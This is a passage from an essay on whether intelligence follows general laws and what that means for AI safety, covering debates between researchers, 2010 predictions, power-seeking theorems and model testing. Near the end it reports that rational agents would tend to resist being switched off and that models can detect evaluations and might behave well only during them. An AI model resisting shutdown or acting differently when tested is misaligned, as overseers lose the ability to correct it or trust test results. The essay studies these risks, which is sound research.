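Here c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose a crow gives up one chick of its own so that its sister can raise three more. Full sisters have r = 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, and the gene for helping spreads. For a cousin, r = 1/8, so rb is only 0.375 and the gene doesn't spread. The rule can be applied to both ants and crows without a complete equation for the fitness of either.

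Another researcher doubted that engineers could build much on a theory like this. Complicated technology has many layers, and each must be reliable enough that people working on the next can forget about it. A programmer who writes "x + y" doesn't think about how the chip adds. If each of ten layers works 99.9% of the time, all ten work together about 99% of the time. At 90% per layer, that falls to 35%. On this view, engineers can build many layers on theories of physics but not on loose theories of rationality.

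Demski answered that safety can come from a different kind of argument. Experts in computer security look for an argument that rests on very few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and they don't need an exact model of every attacker. If an argument rests on three independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 97% chance that all three are true. This is a good answer if such arguments exist for AI, but nobody has yet found one for a highly capable system.

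In practice, Ngo and Demski's disagreement was fairly narrow. Both thought there was more to learn about rationality, and both doubted that researchers would learn it in time to affect real AI systems. Demski worked on it anyway because he thought people couldn't make powerful AI safe with high confidence without understanding rationality better. So someone can reject the "realism" Ngo described and still want the theory, if the alternatives look bad enough.

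### The coastline of Africa

Vanessa Kosoy, whose analogy with computation also favours a general theory, thought Ngo was wrong about fitness, because biologists study evolution with mathematics all the time. She agreed that brains are full of accidents, but said a theory of intelligence should describe the whole range of possible minds rather than one arbitrary example. Similarly, geology can explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa.

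A critic objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools. A cleverer method takes about n^2.8, and far more complicated ones take about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, these methods take about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. If intelligence is like this, the best algorithms for it may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

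Kosoy replied that there are two likely possibilities. Either there is a best exponent and a reasonably simple algorithm that achieves it, or the algorithms keep getting longer as they get faster and become impractically hard to find. She expected mathematicians to be able to prove whichever is true. In both cases there would be a theory of how performance depends on complexity, even if the best algorithms were incomprehensible.

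That would satisfy a mathematician, but it may not be enough for someone deciding whether to switch a system on. Training a large network is a search that takes a lot of computation and produces a very long, obscure program, much like Kosoy's less convenient possibility. Even with a theory of which programs such searches can find, we might still be unable to tell whether a particular one is safe.

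### Is there such a thing as perfect rationality?

After reading Demski's reply, Ngo divided his original question into two: how lawlike the best description of intelligence will turn out to be, and whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, which we could call perfect rationality. A subject can have laws before anyone understands its nature. Scientists knew how voltage, current and resistance were related, for example, before they knew about electrons. A concept can also be sound without having a well-defined limit. Fitness can be a sound concept even though "perfect fitness" makes little sense, since it would presumably mean an animal that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring.

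Ngo kept the name "realism about rationality" for the belief in a well-defined limit, and thought MIRI relied on it too much. Demski partly agreed, but denied that MIRI studied only perfect reasoners. One of its best-known results, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its estimates improve as it computes for longer, so it is about reasoners with limited time. Demski admitted it still needs massive computing power.

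Ngo made the same complaint in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He compared reasoning from ideal agents to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. Filan suggested that such reasoning could still be useful, because if he could think of a strategy that a perfectly rational AI would use, such as manipulating people, then an AI smarter than him could think of it too.

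Ngo answered that an AI also has to want to use the strategy, and that training shapes what it wants in a messy way. He gave the example of dogs, which people have bred for thousands of years. In theory, a dog that took over the world could have as many puppies as it liked, but breeding hasn't made dogs want to take over the world. The example is only partly reassuring about motives, because no dog could take over the world if it tried, so breeders have never selected among dogs that could.

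Ngo has since changed his position "dramatically", as he wrote in a comment on Altair's essay in the autumn of 2025. He said he now held something very close to the view he had once criticised, though he would have to reread his old essay to see exactly how close. He now thinks that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Ngo has been looking for a "scale-free" theory of agents, which would apply to a single mind, a company or a whole society. He treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate. One critic expects such a theory to explain some broad patterns, such as that companies plan about as far ahead as it would take competitors to ruin them. The same critic doubts it could explain how millions of people built a country and sent rockets to the moon. Ngo's comment gave no new evidence, so it doesn't settle the dispute. But his view of agents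 as coalitions does suggest that one can hope for exact laws of intelligence without basing them on a perfectly rational individual.

### The 2010 predictions and their record

Eight years before Ngo's essay, Salamon and colleagues listed what to expect if intelligence is "intelligible", by which they mean that it follows from simple principles, and what to expect if it isn't. The table compares their expectations with what has happened.

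| Question | If intelligence is intelligible | If it isn't | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces human-level AI? | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware or an accumulation of special tricks | A few general ideas and vastly more hardware |
| How much warning is there? | Little | More, because progress is gradual | Years of visible progress, with jumps on particular tests |
| What comes from neuroscience? | AI inspired by the brain, before anyone can copy a whole brain | Tricks borrowed from the brain | No copy of a human brain, and most progress came from elsewhere |
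| Are superhuman AIs much better than people at designing AI? | Yes | Less likely | AI does much of the work, but people still direct it |
| Does AI improve suddenly once it passes people? | Perhaps | Probably not | Fast improvement, but no single leap |
| Can people understand the designs? | Perhaps well enough to demonstrate that they are safe | No | No |

The first row doesn't fit either column well. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was an important idea, and much of the later progress came from making transformers bigger. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and almost the same design. Ngo told Filan that neural networks had been improving with more computing power for about 70 years, with relatively few big changes to the algorithms. Salamon and colleagues treated more hardware as the alternative to a breakthrough, and didn't list the possibility that a simple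 method might work only with an enormous amount of hardware.

People can see the general trend in AI progress coming and still have little warning of a particular ability. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has quickened since then, and scores on some very hard tests have gone from almost nothing to nearly perfect in little more than a year.

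The prediction about neuroscience has hardly been tested, because it applied only if progress came through neuroscience. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with around 86 billion in a human brain.

AI now helps to improve AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had sped up one of the calculations used to train the company's own models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AI systems have since taken over much of the programming and some of the research at the leading companies. We don't yet know how large an advantage they will have when nobody directs them.

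The last row matters most for safety, and the evidence on it is the clearest. Nobody understands the best models well enough to demonstrate that they are safe. Salamon and colleagues expected simple principles and transparent designs to go together, but so far a fairly simple training method has produced very opaque systems. Byrnes and Kaarel argued about this possibility. Because a simple method can produce an opaque system, the opacity of current models is only weak evidence against simple principles.

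In 2010 they weakly favoured intelligibility, and so expected AI to arrive fairly abruptly. Part of their evidence was historical, and it was as mixed as the later record. Human communities became more capable through general inventions, such as the scientific method and market economics, and through thousands of special ones, including potato farming and plastics.

### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that similar assumptions affect nearly everything AI researchers do. In their terms, a realist believes that one universal process makes every intelligent system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist denies all of this and thinks there are many kinds of intelligence with no common scale.

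Desert ants illustrate the difference. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north can head straight back to its nest, 50 metres away, because it has kept track of distances and directions. This method works well in a desert but badly in a forest full of obstacles. A realist would say that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, finding a good path. A pluralist would say that "the same problem" exists only in the mind of the person comparing them.

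According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists build tests that combine many subjects into one score, while pluralists test each ability separately. When errors fall smoothly as models get bigger, realists see progress towards a universal algorithm, and pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they have chosen. When a model fails at something, realists look for an engineering solution, while pluralists suspect that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person.

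Their main example doesn't show this very well, because the two sides weren't interpreting the same results. They contrast a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which found "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4, with an essay warning against such claims that Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out. Some of these disagreements are also more empirical than Oldenburg and colleagues suggest. If a critic predicts that bigger models will never overcome a particular failure, people can test that prediction when bigger models come out, and newer models have overcome many of the failures that earlier critics listed.

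Realists supposedly worry about a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals, and look for alignment methods that would work for any system. Pluralists supposedly worry more about present harms, such as biased software in criminal courts, and want separate safeguards for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues expect realists to favour laws based on what a system can do, and pluralists to favour laws based on how people use it. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach. The Act regulates many systems by their use, but it also has special rules for general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it combines the two approaches.

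They accept that people can hold mixed positions, for instance by believing in a universal process but testing one ability at a time because no universal test is practical yet. The connection between generality and risk is even looser. A machine better than anyone at hacking, persuasion and planning would be dangerous even if those abilities had nothing in common. Ngo made a similar argument to Filan, borrowed from a parody paper that "proves" nobody can build a machine bigger than a person because size has several dimensions, even though a lorry is bigger than a person.

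Oldenburg and colleagues observe that if every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, the word stops being useful. They suggest asking about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to others. That seems a better question for safety, and answering it doesn't require a general scale of intelligence.

### A useful concept without a theory

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book, answers yes. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea. People have designed machines that outdo both, although their ancestors never had to build anything much more complicated than a spear.

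Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. The method behind AlphaGo was more general than Deep Blue's, but neither program could drive to a shop and buy milk. They admit that they can't precisely measure what counts as "a wider range" of challenges, and that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They wish people would develop one before building generally intelligent machines, because such a theory might make the technical problem easier.

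In the meantime, they suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine Alice, who memorises a separate route for each errand in a new town, and Beth, who studies a map. Ten places make 45 pairs, and Alice needs a route for each pair. Beth needs only the map, which will also help her when a road is closed. The world-model theorem makes one version of this idea exact for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

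A vague concept of intelligence can justify caution about AI. Ngo pointed out to Filan that the Industrial Revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy, even though energy was central to it. But a vague concept can't provide a guarantee, and it helps little with specific questions, such as whether next year's model will need stronger safeguards than this year's.

### When the architecture changes

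A general theory could support conclusions about systems that don't exist yet. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021. In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork in a corridor, with one room to the left and three to the right. If we know nothing about its goal, each room is equally likely to be the one it wants most, so going right has a three-in-four chance of being the best first move. Turner and colleagues showed that in many environments, keeping more options open is likewise best for most goals. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few options, so with most goals, a perfectly rational agent would have a reason to prevent it.

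This result doesn't depend on neurons or transformers, so a change of architecture can't make it false. But it is about perfectly rational agents, and Ngo's objection about dogs applies to it. For each new kind of system, someone would have to check whether training produces agents close enough to the ideal, and the proof doesn't help with that. General theorems are most useful for identifying what could go wrong, and they seldom show whether it is going wrong in a particular model.

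A theory of one family of systems can be much more specific than a general theory. Scaling laws help developers predict the error of a larger transformer before they train it. Researchers can sometimes find the features that a language model uses for a particular idea and adjust them to change its behaviour. A general theory does not give anyone that kind of control over an individual system.

Such knowledge may not apply to a new design. Ngo complained to Filan that architectures change every couple of years, so the people who study the insides of networks have to start again on systems that may work quite differently. But in 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several methods developed for transformers on Mamba and another design, neither of which uses the transformer's main mechanism, and most of the methods still worked. All these networks were trained in similar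 ways on similar text, so the methods might do worse on a system that learned differently.

Testers can measure how often a model does something dangerous without a theory of how it works. If they give it 3,000 tasks chosen at random from those it will meet in use, and it does nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that it will do something dangerous in fewer than one task in a thousand. An error rate that low would be excellent for a chess engine, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still give up to 100,000 dangerous responses daily. Testers would need millions of tasks to show that the rate is much lower.

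The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often detect when they were being tested, though less reliably than people could. A model that can detect tests could behave well only during them. Testers can usually reuse their tasks for a new architecture, but they have to run them all again because the old results apply only to the old model.
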